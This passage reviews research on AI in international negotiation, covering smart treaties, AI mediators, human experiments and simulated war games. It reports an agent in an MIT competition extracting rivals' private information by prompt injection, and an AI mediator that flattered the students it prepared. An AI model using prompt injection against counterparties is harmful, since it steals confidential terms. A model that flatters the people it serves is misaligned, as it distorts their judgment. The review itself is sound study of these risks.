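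Other proposals would take the decision to punish away from governments. In 2020, Bernhard Reinsberg suggested writing treaties as programs on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that a network of computers maintains. The program would transfer money from a violator to its victims without anyone's approval. *Smart treaties* (Lehmann, 2025) examines how this would work and finds much less automation than the proposal suggests.

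Such a program can pay out only money it already holds, so every party has to deposit its potential fine beforehand. This makes it a form of escrow, in which a third party holds money until agreed conditions are met. In the 100-country example, a member that cheats saves 2.5 but loses the benefit of 1 from its own contribution, so any deposit above 1.5 deters cheating if detection is certain. However, the program cannot fine a country that never joins, because that country has not made a deposit.

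The program also cannot observe the world, so a person or institution has to report violations to it and becomes the real judge. Sensors could report violations automatically, but then whoever controls the sensors decides who pays. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of innocent countries each year, it would take the deposits of about five honest members, whereas a human court could ask questions first. If the system also missed one violation in ten, the deposit needed for deterrence would rise to almost 1.8.

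People can also override the program. In 2016 a thief exploited a programming error to take $50 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and the people who ran the network rewrote the blockchain's history to reverse the theft. A government therefore can't count on such a contract to make a penalty irreversible, because the people who run the network can undo it if they are determined enough.

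AI might arbitrate disputes. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes an AI arbitrator that would gather evidence, hear both sides, explain its decision and release money from escrow. Parties willing to pay could appeal to a human. Forethought thinks language models can already do basic versions of most of this, but says the system would also need neutrality that both sides can verify, which is not attainable today.

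Lehmann thinks conventional escrow in ordinary money would work better than the blockchain version, and governments have used it. Iran deposited the equivalent of almost $4 billion in today's money under the Algiers Accords of 1981, and Libya placed about $4.6 billion with a Swiss bank in 2003 to have sanctions lifted. These cases show that governments will put up large sums when they badly want something in return, but a free rider that is comfortable with the status quo has no such motive.

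### Decision systems that others can inspect

Tennenholtz's programs cooperate because they can read each other's code. Governments cannot inspect how each other's cabinets make decisions, but they might be able to inspect AI systems that make decisions on a cabinet's behalf. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) argues that players who know enough about each other to reach an ordinary equilibrium in a single encounter often also know enough to reveal their decision procedures, which would give them better outcomes to choose from.

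Early practical experience was discouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code before playing. Analysing this code was so fragile that the most successful entrants ignored it. Researchers have since tested language models in such games, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). Today's models can surely read code better than the 2013 entrants could, but neural networks are much harder to read than short programs.

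A government could also display one system and run another. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes to prevent this with devices attached to AI chips that would check what the chips are doing and, if the parties wished, enforce rules automatically. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), explains that checking alone may not be enough if a state could suddenly break out of an agreement and gain a decisive lead, because its rival might learn of the breach too late to respond.

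The devices would sit in territory controlled by the government they restrict, so their enclosures would have to withstand attack by a state with money and time. They also suit agreements about AI far better than agreements about climate or disease, because a chip can halt a computation that breaks the rules but cannot close a coal plant or ship vaccines.

Binding a state's physical actions would require machines that control physical things. *Freeing Thucydides*, an openly speculative forum post, imagines rival powers handing their weapons to AI systems that would enforce a settlement indefinitely, an idea it credits to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The closest precedent is the American states' transfer of military power to a federal government. The post argues that leaders will come to rely on AI to run their armed forces anyway, and that a settlement need only be better than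 war or defeat.

One reader objected that rising stakes might make leaders strike before they reached a settlement. Sovereignty is a more ordinary obstacle. Governments have not given WHO's secretariat power over them even in a pandemic, and giving up control of nuclear weapons would be a far larger concession.

### Cheap bargaining

Forethought also imagines AI delegates that learn what each party wants and negotiate through a neutral AI mediator, which can receive confidential information without passing it on. This could help a great deal when almost two hundred governments each attach different conditions to their offers, because people would struggle to find the combination of thresholds that brings in the most countries. Parties would still sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, a problem that Forethought says no design can entirely remove.

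However, faster bargaining would not expand the 100-country agreement beyond three members, because Barrett already assumes that members bargain perfectly. Their ability to renegotiate makes the threat to punish a country for leaving less believable. If AI let the other 99 countries draft a replacement treaty in an afternoon, a country thinking of leaving would have even less reason to believe that its departure would end the agreement. Faster bargaining should help most where countries want different things and have not yet found a trade, and least where every country understands the deal and hopes to benefit without contributing.

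### Threats and bad bargains

A device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that AI systems with a strong ability to make commitments could avoid common failures of human diplomacy but also destroy a great deal of value, because threats would become a more practical strategy.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) adds that such systems may never reach an equilibrium. Each side may commit early to force the other to yield, or refuse to learn of the other's commitments to avoid being influenced by them. Human negotiators also bluff by claiming to be committed, but they can back down. Suppose a country with the only samples of a new virus binds itself to release them for at least 30% of the resulting vaccines, while the manufacturers have bound themselves to offer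 at most 20%. Nobody gets a vaccine, although both sides would have preferred 25% to nothing.

Some agreements that hold would be worse than not having this technology. The theorems on conditional commitment cover oppressive bargains as well as fair ones, since they require only that each party do no worse than it would if the others turned against it. In the 100-country example, if payments are possible, one dominant country could demand 97 of the 97.5 that each of the others gains. The others might accept, since they would each keep 0.5 and would otherwise get zero. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that a settlement would serve whoever held power when the parties made it, and that leaders with loyal AI systems could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

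Mistakes would last as well. A government might bind itself to a vaccine-sharing formula that fits influenza and then face a disease that spreads differently. Letting the parties revise the agreement would help, but in the 100-country example the power to revise is what makes the threat of punishment not credible. A fixed expiry date would be a compromise that limits how long a bad bargain lasts, though countries that had grown rich from the bargain would enter the next negotiation stronger.

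### Tariffs and participation clauses

Treaty-makers already have a simple form of conditional commitment, the minimum-participation clause. A treaty with this clause takes effect only after a set number of countries have ratified it, so early signatories do not risk acting alone. A clause requiring all 100 countries is the same as "contribute only if all do", and it has the same weakness, because 99 countries waiting for the last one would want to lower the number. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mainly help countries coordinate and do little to deter free riding. Once sixty countries have ratified the Pandemic Agreement, for example, whether it takes effect no longer depends on any other country joining.

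Trade measures deal with free riders more directly. Members of a climate club cut their own emissions and put tariffs on imports from countries that do not. In the 100-country example, a country saves 1.5 by staying out. Suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.03. With 40 members the outsider loses 1.2 and stays out, but with 60 it loses 1.8 and joins. Once membership passes 50, every remaining country has a reason to join, and the club can grow to all 100. Tariffs also work well with a minimum membership rule, because if the treaty takes effect only at 60 members, early signatories pay nothing until the tariffs are high enough to bring in the rest.

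This calculation leaves out what tariffs cost the countries that impose them and the retaliation they may provoke. If a tariff hurts members more than they would gain from another country contributing, they will eventually lift it, and outsiders know this. But unlike an automatic fine, a tariff can penalize countries that never signed an agreement, and a government can impose it at its own border without giving up any sovereignty.

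The main success is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Barrett credits its threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riders and points out that the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that predates the Paris Agreement, had no such mechanism. But Montreal was an easier case, because protecting the ozone layer was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. The sanctions had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to them, whereas a climate club would have to change the behaviour of large industrial emitters. A club would also need credible figures for the carbon emitted in making each import, which AI could probably supply much sooner than it could enforce a treaty.

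## Experiments with AI assistance for human negotiators

Negotiators often miss deals that would benefit all of them, although bargaining theory usually assumes they find every one. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a review of 32 studies in which people who wanted the same outcome on an issue failed to get it in one agreement in five. Negotiators hide what they want because the other side might exploit it, and they overlook trades because weighing many issues at once is hard. Language models could plausibly help with both problems. Researchers have tested this on several thousand people, but very few of them were diplomats.

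### Confidential go-betweens

Yang and Nyarko recruited 344 people in the United States, who bargained in pairs over the sale of a web domain for a bonus of up to $3 each. Some pairs kept the deal they reached. For the other pairs, a language model then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and drafted a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted it.

The model was introduced after the deal because negotiators can then be more open about their needs. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide this while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could demand more. Once the two have a deal that either can fall back on, the buyer can safely admit the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

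Both sides accepted the model's proposed deal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). People in the pairs with a go-between rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for people in the other pairs. Some of that difference may come from the attention of an interviewer, since the other pairs were not interviewed.

A bigger limitation is that the proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of 75 pairs. They added terms that the pairs had neglected, such as the payment date and who would handle the transfer. In climate and pandemic talks, governments fight mainly over who pays and how much, and this experiment gives little reason to think that AI can settle those disputes.

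Angry disputes are harder to mediate than sales. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 164 people played an online seller in a quarrel over a sports jersey, with an AI system as the buyer. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human ones and suggested more trade-offs. The evidence that they also helped the two sides find more valuable deals was only marginally significant. Only one side of each dispute was human, and the mediators could see both sides' priorities, which governments would be reluctant to reveal.

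AI can also help people prepare for negotiations. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, asked 38 students to prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, noise and guests. Twenty talked to an AI system for about ten minutes and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. The AI's estimates of what the students wanted had a 36% smaller error than the professionals' estimates.

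However, the AI flattered the students. About 37% of its messages affirmed what they had said, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages. Students who had talked to the AI attached slightly more importance to the disputed issues afterwards, while those who had talked to a human attached less. This would be a serious fault in a tool for diplomats, who prepare partly to work out where they can make concessions. Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions and tried again with 22 students. Affirming messages fell to 17%, but the rise in trust was no longer statistically significant. The results do not show whether the students had become more flexible, and nobody in either study went on to negotiate.

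### Help for one side or both

*When AI Joins the Table* (Rana, 2025) reports an experiment in which 120 senior executives bargained over the sale of a law firm's specialist books. Those with AI could use it during an hour of preparation and one three-minute break. When only one side had AI, assisted buyers did 48.2% better than their counterparts and assisted sellers 40.6% better. When both sides had it, their joint gains were 84.4% higher than in negotiations without AI, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2%.

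These effects are huge, but the study was small, with fifteen negotiations in each condition. Rana's accounts of how the gains arose also conflict. The summary deposited with the research data reports a 28.7% increase in information sharing, while the description of Rana's podcast episode *The Future of Negotiation* (from AI meets Negotiation Expertise) mentions a decrease. The direction of the main results is believable, but the percentages are a weak basis for predictions about diplomacy.

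*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, found much smaller gains. In it, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, where each chip was worth a different amount to each player. Everyone played three games, one with an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with an AI coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with an AI delegate that could move on the player's behalf. Earlier groups without AI had achieved 54% of the largest possible gain. Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, the coach 3 and the adviser less than 1. None of these effects was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

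Nevertheless, 44% of players preferred the adviser, while 19% preferred the delegate. When players accepted the adviser's suggestions, the trades were about as valuable as the delegate's. But players often changed or ignored the suggestions and went back to cautious swaps that looked even. Governments would surely be more reluctant than these players to let a machine make offers for them, so they would mostly use the adviser, which had almost no benefit in this experiment.

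Rana's executives also used AI only as an adviser, yet apparently gained a great deal. They had two and a half hours of training and an hour to prepare, whereas Zhu's chip traders had 60 seconds a turn and spent ten of them waiting for the AI. A delegation planning for a summit has time to prepare, as the executives did, but it is rushed like the chip traders when a new draft arrives at three in the morning on the last night.

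Training is a less risky use. People who used a coaching system that pointed out their mistakes after a practice negotiation did significantly better in the next one than people who got no feedback, according to the Program on Negotiation's *PON AI Summit*.

The models' negotiating skill is becoming less of a limit. *PieArena* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or beat business students who had taken a semester of negotiation classes. But skill is uneven. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues found that four leading models took extreme positions and largely ignored which side had more leverage, while human negotiators adapted to it.

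### Tests with simulated negotiators

Some widely quoted results come from AI agents negotiating with one another, with no human negotiators involved. In an MIT competition in February 2025, people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations about a chair, a tenancy and a job. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that agents instructed to be warm generally did better than cold or ruthless ones. Aggressive agents sometimes got good terms but more often ended up with no deal.

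One of the agents that took the most value for itself tried to make its opponents reveal private information through prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a message so that the model reading it follows them. A person would probably have noticed the trick. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the research paper on the competition, notes that Walmart already uses an automated system to negotiate with suppliers, so this weakness is a practical concern. A government would have much more to lose than a supermarket if its agent revealed its minimum terms.

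*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used language models to play every party in six training exercises on subjects such as drug prices and environmental policy. It compared a generic AI mediator with one that looked for misunderstandings, anger and faulty reasoning before choosing how to intervene. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated how much each pair of parties agreed. The table shows the average rise in that rating, in per cent, from the first ten turns of a conversation to the last ten.

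| Behaviour of the simulated parties | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially skilled mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |
| No set style | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Avoiding conflict | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |

Compared with having no mediator, the socially skilled mediator helped most when the parties were accommodating or competing. When the parties avoided conflict, by putting off contentious subjects and settling the easy ones first, both mediators did worse than no mediator. Treaty talks often proceed this way, so an AI mediator that is quick to intervene might get in the way.

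Each figure is an average of only 30 conversations, and GPT-4.1 was both the mediator and the judge. Human raters agreed with its judgments of which passages showed more consensus 91% of the time, which supports the scoring but is not evidence that the simulated parties behave like people.

### Statements that opposed groups can endorse

The best-known study of AI mediation asked people only to agree on a statement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" with 5,734 participants. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the winning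 statement. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' in a modest 56% of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement also fell in groups with AI mediation but not in groups that talked without a mediator. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on speed, because the system needed seconds where human mediators needed minutes. They add that the system first represented majority and minority views in proportion, but gave minorities extra weight after the round of criticism.

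Later work has mostly questioned whether people would want this. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by the scholar Volpe that a system built to maximise agreement may undermine deliberation, which has a wider purpose than consensus. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read and write everything themselves, and explores AI representatives that would deliberate for them. For diplomacy, the main weakness is that participants give up nothing when they endorse a statement about the voting age.

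*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes a much harder test of a similar method. From April to July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used the method to write joint demands to world leaders. Participants answered questions anonymously and voted on each other's answers. An algorithm selected answers with support across the groups, partly by ranking each answer by its support in the group that liked it least, so a larger group could not outvote a smaller one. A language model merged the best answers into statements, and human experts checked them before a final vote. Every final statement had the support of at least 84% of participants on each side.

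That is impressive in the middle of a war. But Konya and colleagues call their work a case study rather than research, and it had no comparison group working without AI. The participants were already working for peace, and none of them could commit a government to anything.

### Trials by diplomats

In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries used an AI tool in Bonn to set out their priorities and find overlaps. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* reports that 91% of participants discovered something they would otherwise have missed, that empathy rose by 35%, and that coordination took 60% less time.

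The founders of ComplexChaos, the start-up that ran the pilot with a negotiation centre, wrote the article, and the figures come from participants' feedback on the tool after the session. They mention no group that did the same work without it, and no effect on the climate talks themselves. The pilot also tested coordination among countries with broadly similar interests, which is useful to a small bloc but easier than bargaining with an opponent.

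The United Nations has more experience with online consultation. Konya and colleagues count over 60 UN digital dialogues since 2020, including one that supported ceasefire talks in Libya. These dialogues let mediators hear from many people at once, but the count does not measure how much they influenced the talks.

Other plans are at an earlier stage. At a February 2026 session on MOVE 37, a Harvard project on AI in diplomacy, researchers described tools to track countries' positions and to transcribe and translate meetings live. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, recalled that negotiators from 193 countries had to handle 55,000 comments on a single UNESCO text, and said AI could have mapped where each country stood. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) also reports another speaker's warning that most AI pilots in government are never systematically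 evaluated.

### Large and small delegations

*Diplomacy in the AI Era* (Foloppe, 2025) defines a small delegation as one with five diplomats or fewer at the UN in Geneva. The Central African Republic has four. Small delegations cannot attend every meeting, and they often receive drafts in a language their diplomats do not read well, because the UN has cut its spending on translation and interpretation.

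AI should narrow the gap between large and small delegations on tasks where there is only so much work to do. A climate summit can produce 100,000 pages of documents. Suppose each diplomat can read 1,000 of them. A delegation of five can then read 5% of the pages, and a delegation of 100 can read them all. If AI makes everyone ten times faster, the small delegation can read half the pages, while the large one gains no coverage because it could already read everything. Much the same is true of translation.

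Strategy has no such limit. If AI also makes diplomats ten times faster at working out how each rival would respond to a concession, the large delegation still has twenty times the capacity and can explore far more options. It can also afford better models and specialists to run them.

In Rana's experiment, AI help for one side strongly favoured that side, while equal help left the two sides nearly level. However, equal access to a model does not guarantee equal ability to use it. Foloppe, who interviewed diplomats in Geneva, concludes that AI can make small delegations more effective if they have training, suitable tools and secure data, but could otherwise increase the imbalance between delegations. *PieArena* found that extra software to guide the models' reasoning improved weaker models a great deal and the best ones only a little, so a delegation with a cheaper model may be able to partly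 catch up.

### Bad advice, mistranslation and leaks

Small delegations also have the fewest people to catch an AI's mistakes. In June 2025 the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT) asked six leading models for advice on real conflicts in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two teams of five researchers scored the answers on ten principles of professional practice, such as asking about the situation before giving advice and disclosing risks. The average score was 27 out of 100, with a range from 20.7 for DeepSeek to 37.8 for Google's Gemini.

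The test measured whether the models behaved like careful professionals, so a low score does not prove that the advice would have failed. IFIT believes developers could correct much of the problem by changing their models' standing instructions, and all six companies have since released much stronger models. Still, people without an expert to consult are the most likely to rely on a chatbot's first answer and the least likely to notice that it should have asked them something first.

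Small translation errors can matter. In the last hours of the 2015 Paris talks, American negotiators insisted on changing a draft that said rich countries "shall" cut emissions to say "should", because a binding duty might have needed US Senate approval. A translation that blurred this distinction could mislead a delegation about whether the cuts were binding, even if it got 99% of the words right. Konya and colleagues met a related difficulty with Hebrew and Arabic, where word choice can signal a political position.

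Confidentiality is probably the greatest obstacle for the most promising tools. Yang and Nyarko's go-between works only if both sides give it confidential information. Although volunteers risked only a $3 bonus by doing so, a government would be revealing its minimum terms to a system that an opponent might trick, hack or own.

The supplier's nationality also matters. In Bonn, African negotiators entered their priorities into a Silicon Valley start-up's tool, which uses OpenAI's models, while the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement. There is no sign that anyone misused the data. But a foreign supplier can come under pressure from its own government, and it can change or withdraw a model during a negotiation. A government can run a downloadable model on its own computers instead, if it has the staff. Speakers at the MOVE 37 session mentioned a Swiss model for diplomatic use trained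 on more than 100 languages.

### Why governments are harder to help than volunteers

The volunteers in these experiments could accept a good proposal as soon as they saw it, but diplomats may need new instructions from their governments before agreeing to anything outside their mandate. Cabinets and parliaments can then reject what the diplomats have agreed to.

An AI tool that usually satisfies two people may rarely satisfy two hundred governments. In Yang and Nyarko's 75 pairs, 139 of 150 people, or about 93%, accepted the AI's proposal. If each side also needed the consent of a cabinet and a parliament, and each of these was just as willing, all six would agree only about 63% of the time. If 194 governments had to accept, as they do when one objection can block a decision, the chance would be less than one in two million. The real odds are much better, because governments do not decide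 independently and negotiators can revise a proposal until the objections stop.

Yang and Nyarko also told participants that they were not competing with their partners for the bonus. Nuclear rivals do compete, so each may refuse a deal that makes both safer if the deal helps the other more. No mediator can find a trade that leaves each ahead of the other.

Some governments understand the available deals but would rather have no deal. A country that profits from selling oil may want a climate summit to end without a text on fossil fuels. AI would also help its delegation block such a text, by finding procedural objections faster and drafting more amendments that other delegations would have to read.

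## Simulated negotiations and shared computer models

Researchers cannot rerun a real climate summit under different rules to see which rules lead to deeper emissions cuts, so they simulate thousands of summits on computers to explore which agreements countries would make and keep. Diplomats have also used computer models to settle factual disputes during real negotiations, a more modest use with a better record.

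### Climate clubs with learning members

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes RICE-N, a simulation in which regions negotiate over emissions and then act. It builds on RICE, an older model in which each region has its own capital, population and technology. Production causes emissions, which warm the planet, and the warming reduces every region's output. In RICE-N, each region is a learning agent, a program that tries out policies over many simulated decades and gradually uses the ones that raised its score more often.

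According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), at each five-year step a simulated region chooses how much to save, how far to cut emissions, how much to import and what tariffs to charge. Its score depends on how much its people consume, so it can gain by free riding on other regions' cuts.

Zhang and colleagues added a round of negotiation before these choices and compared two sets of rules. Under Bilateral Negotiation, each region offers every other region a deal that sets a cut for both. A region that accepts deals requiring cuts of 30% and 50% must cut by 50%. Under Basic Club, regions propose a common rate, those that accept it form a club, and members charge tariffs on goods from regions that do less. Zhang and colleagues found that both sets of rules significantly reduced warming at a small cost in output, and spread the cost of the cuts more evenly than when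 regions did not negotiate.

Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, simulated an early version of the club and reported warming of 2.09°C over a century, compared with 4.43°C without negotiation. But the program did not let a region cut emissions by less than the rate it had accepted. When the team let regions break their promises, warming rose to 3.20°C, and almost half of the club's benefit disappeared. The 2.09°C figure is therefore an estimate of what a club could achieve if its members were certain to keep their promises.

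A companion entry from the same team, also titled *AI4GCC* (2023), found that tariffs had practically no effect on the climate or the economy in the early version of RICE-N, so fear of tariffs probably did not produce the early result. In the 2025 version, foreign tariffs reduce a region's consumption, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the club as self-sustaining in the configurations tested.

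That is encouraging for the theory of climate clubs, but learning agents provide weaker evidence than a proof. They are not guaranteed to find their best strategies, and a different random starting point can lead to different behaviour. A region that stays in the club may not have learned how to gain by leaving. The early agents also seem to have missed obvious differences between regions. *Dynamic Grouping for Climate Change Negotiation* (2023) reports that training gave every region the same minimum cut of 90%.

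The costs were also unequal. In 40 runs of the version that let regions break their promises, Wozny and colleagues found that regions with carbon-heavy economies paid far more for their emissions cuts, and those with little capital paid slightly more. They recommended returning the tariff revenue to poor countries and sharing technology with them, but RICE-N could not simulate either measure at the time.

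A bigger gap is that programmers set the rules of the simulations. *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI* (Marjou, Braud and Fromentoux, 2023) points out that this approach needs at least a majority of players to agree on the rules first. Real governments would have to negotiate over whether to have a club, and a country that expects to pay the club's tariffs would object.

RICE-N also has no domestic politics. Each region is a single decision-maker with a fixed goal, so the model cannot reproduce reversals like those of the United States, which has left the Paris Agreement twice and rejoined it once. Each reversal came after the presidency changed parties, although the costs and benefits of cutting emissions had hardly changed.

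### Penalties for broken promises

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, October 2026) examines what happens when countries can break their word. It simulates four identical countries that make decisions every year from 2016 to 2085. They propose cuts to one another, covering only methane, accept or reject the proposals, and then choose what to do. A country that accepts a deal and falls short incurs a penalty, and the researchers varied its size.

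The table gives the range across three runs for each penalty. Scores are negative because they count only costs, so a score closer to zero is better. The third column gives the largest average cut that any country promised, where 1 is the maximum.

| Penalty | Combined score | Largest average promise | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | not reported | 1.54–1.56°C |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 0.68 | 1.47–1.48°C |
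| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 0.83 | 1.47°C |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 0.32 | 1.47–1.48°C |

Without a penalty, negotiation did not stop free riding, and the countries scored below the −87.12 they would have got by all making the same fixed effort. A low penalty raised the score considerably, although the countries still broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments. A medium penalty ended the violations. With a high penalty, the countries promised much less.

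Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that harsh penalties discourage ambitious commitments. That is plausible, but the weaker commitments seem to have done little harm to the climate in these simulations. Warming was almost the same with a high penalty as with a medium one, so the countries apparently made cuts they had not promised. The best of the three high-penalty runs also scored nearly as well as the medium-penalty runs.

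This simulation has a more detailed climate than RICE-N but no trade and no rich or poor countries. It also applies the penalty automatically, whereas real governments have to decide whether to punish each other. Barrett's theory suggests they would often rather forgive.

### Language models in place of governments

Researchers have begun to use language models as stand-ins for governments because the models can read a briefing, make threats and explain their choices, whereas learning agents work only with numbers. Whether the models cooperate depends heavily on the game.

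In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a game in which each player repeatedly chooses to attack or do nothing. Any attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking an opponent who does nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the opponent attacks. Both players do better if neither attacks than if both do. Each model played 20 games under each condition.

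| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% |
| Three players, length unknown | 81.3% |
| Two players told that there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange messages, length unknown | 42.5% |

These results match what theorists would expect. However, the reduction in wars apparently came from the mention of a message channel in the instructions rather than from anything the players wrote to each other. Almost all the wars in the games with messages began in the first round, before either player could have read a message, and wars after the first round were just as rare in the games without messages.

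Simulated nuclear crises have produced more alarming results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three models in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games. Every turn, each model announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 86%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident built into the simulation escalated a smaller attack or a threat.

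The list included eight concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side back down. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

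The games' design encouraged the models to fight. Every game had a winner, and a model could not win by striking a bargain that left both sides better off. In some scenarios, backing down also risked losing allies.

Models recommend nuclear use much less often when they are asked single questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise a government in 151 scenarios written by experts, half of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, but in only 1.9% of answers. It also recommended no escalation at all more often than any other model, in 58% of answers.

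Longer games explain only part of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and over that many turns a 1.9% chance of nuclear use per turn would lead to nuclear use in about a quarter of games. The two studies used partly different models, but the hostile opponent and the need to win probably matter more. A claim that language models are "escalatory" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the game.

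### Roles, prompts and chance

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in random order, all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the models choose nuclear options more often.

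Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea, although the situation was otherwise identical. The models may have learned something true about North Korean strategy or a stereotype from their training data, and this experiment cannot distinguish the two.

An assigned role can override the incentives that a simulation is supposed to study. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had AI models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in games about environmental policy. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the players' individual interests favored polluting and leaving the pollution unregulated. Models given a description of their character almost never reached this outcome, even when they also had a full table of payoffs. When the researchers removed the descriptions and kept the table, two Qwen models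 reached it in 65–90% of games.

In scenarios where going green was in everybody's interest, however, the larger Qwen model reached a stable outcome 96.1% of the time when it was given descriptions of the delegates but not the payoffs, and only 16.6% of the time when it was given the payoffs but not the descriptions. All four models in this study were small, and stronger ones may follow incentives better. Even so, a researcher who describes one delegate as a committed environmentalist may be deciding the simulation's result in advance.

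Stronger reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at imitating a negotiator. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, distinguishes finding the best move in a negotiation from imitating the people in it, who hesitate, misjudge their leverage and accept imperfect deals. In the study, five agents bargained over a regulation for up to 15 turns, and an authority decided whatever they left unresolved. When the agents had no structured notes, 314 of 315 negotiations ended without agreement.

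Turning on the models' reasoning modes did not change this. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V3.2 made varied moves and softened its positions in 93% of runs of a scenario about electricity cuts. This made its negotiations look realistic until the end, but none reached a deal. When agents kept their own notes on concessions and open issues, most negotiations succeeded. Two models had success rates above 90%, which Andric considers implausibly high. In the American regulatory negotiations on which the scenarios are based, the parties reach full consensus about a third of the time.

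*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students who had role-played governments and organisations in four crises, including a dispute over Greenland and the Arctic. The models received the same briefings and options as the students. They chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. The second-round figure is about what random choice would achieve, since each decision had three to six options. The models also chose significantly more severe actions in the second round, but still justified them in the language of stability and cooperation.

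Matching students would not prove that a model can predict governments. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) models the step-by-step deals of the COP30 climate summit to make simulations more realistic, but its position papers come from people playing countries in an exercise. Cabinet splits, elections and private instructions to diplomats rarely appear in data that researchers can obtain. Language-model simulations are probably most useful for finding weaknesses in a proposed rule, such as a loophole that several different models exploit. Diplomats can then check whether the loophole is real without relying on the simulation.

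### Models that helped diplomats agree

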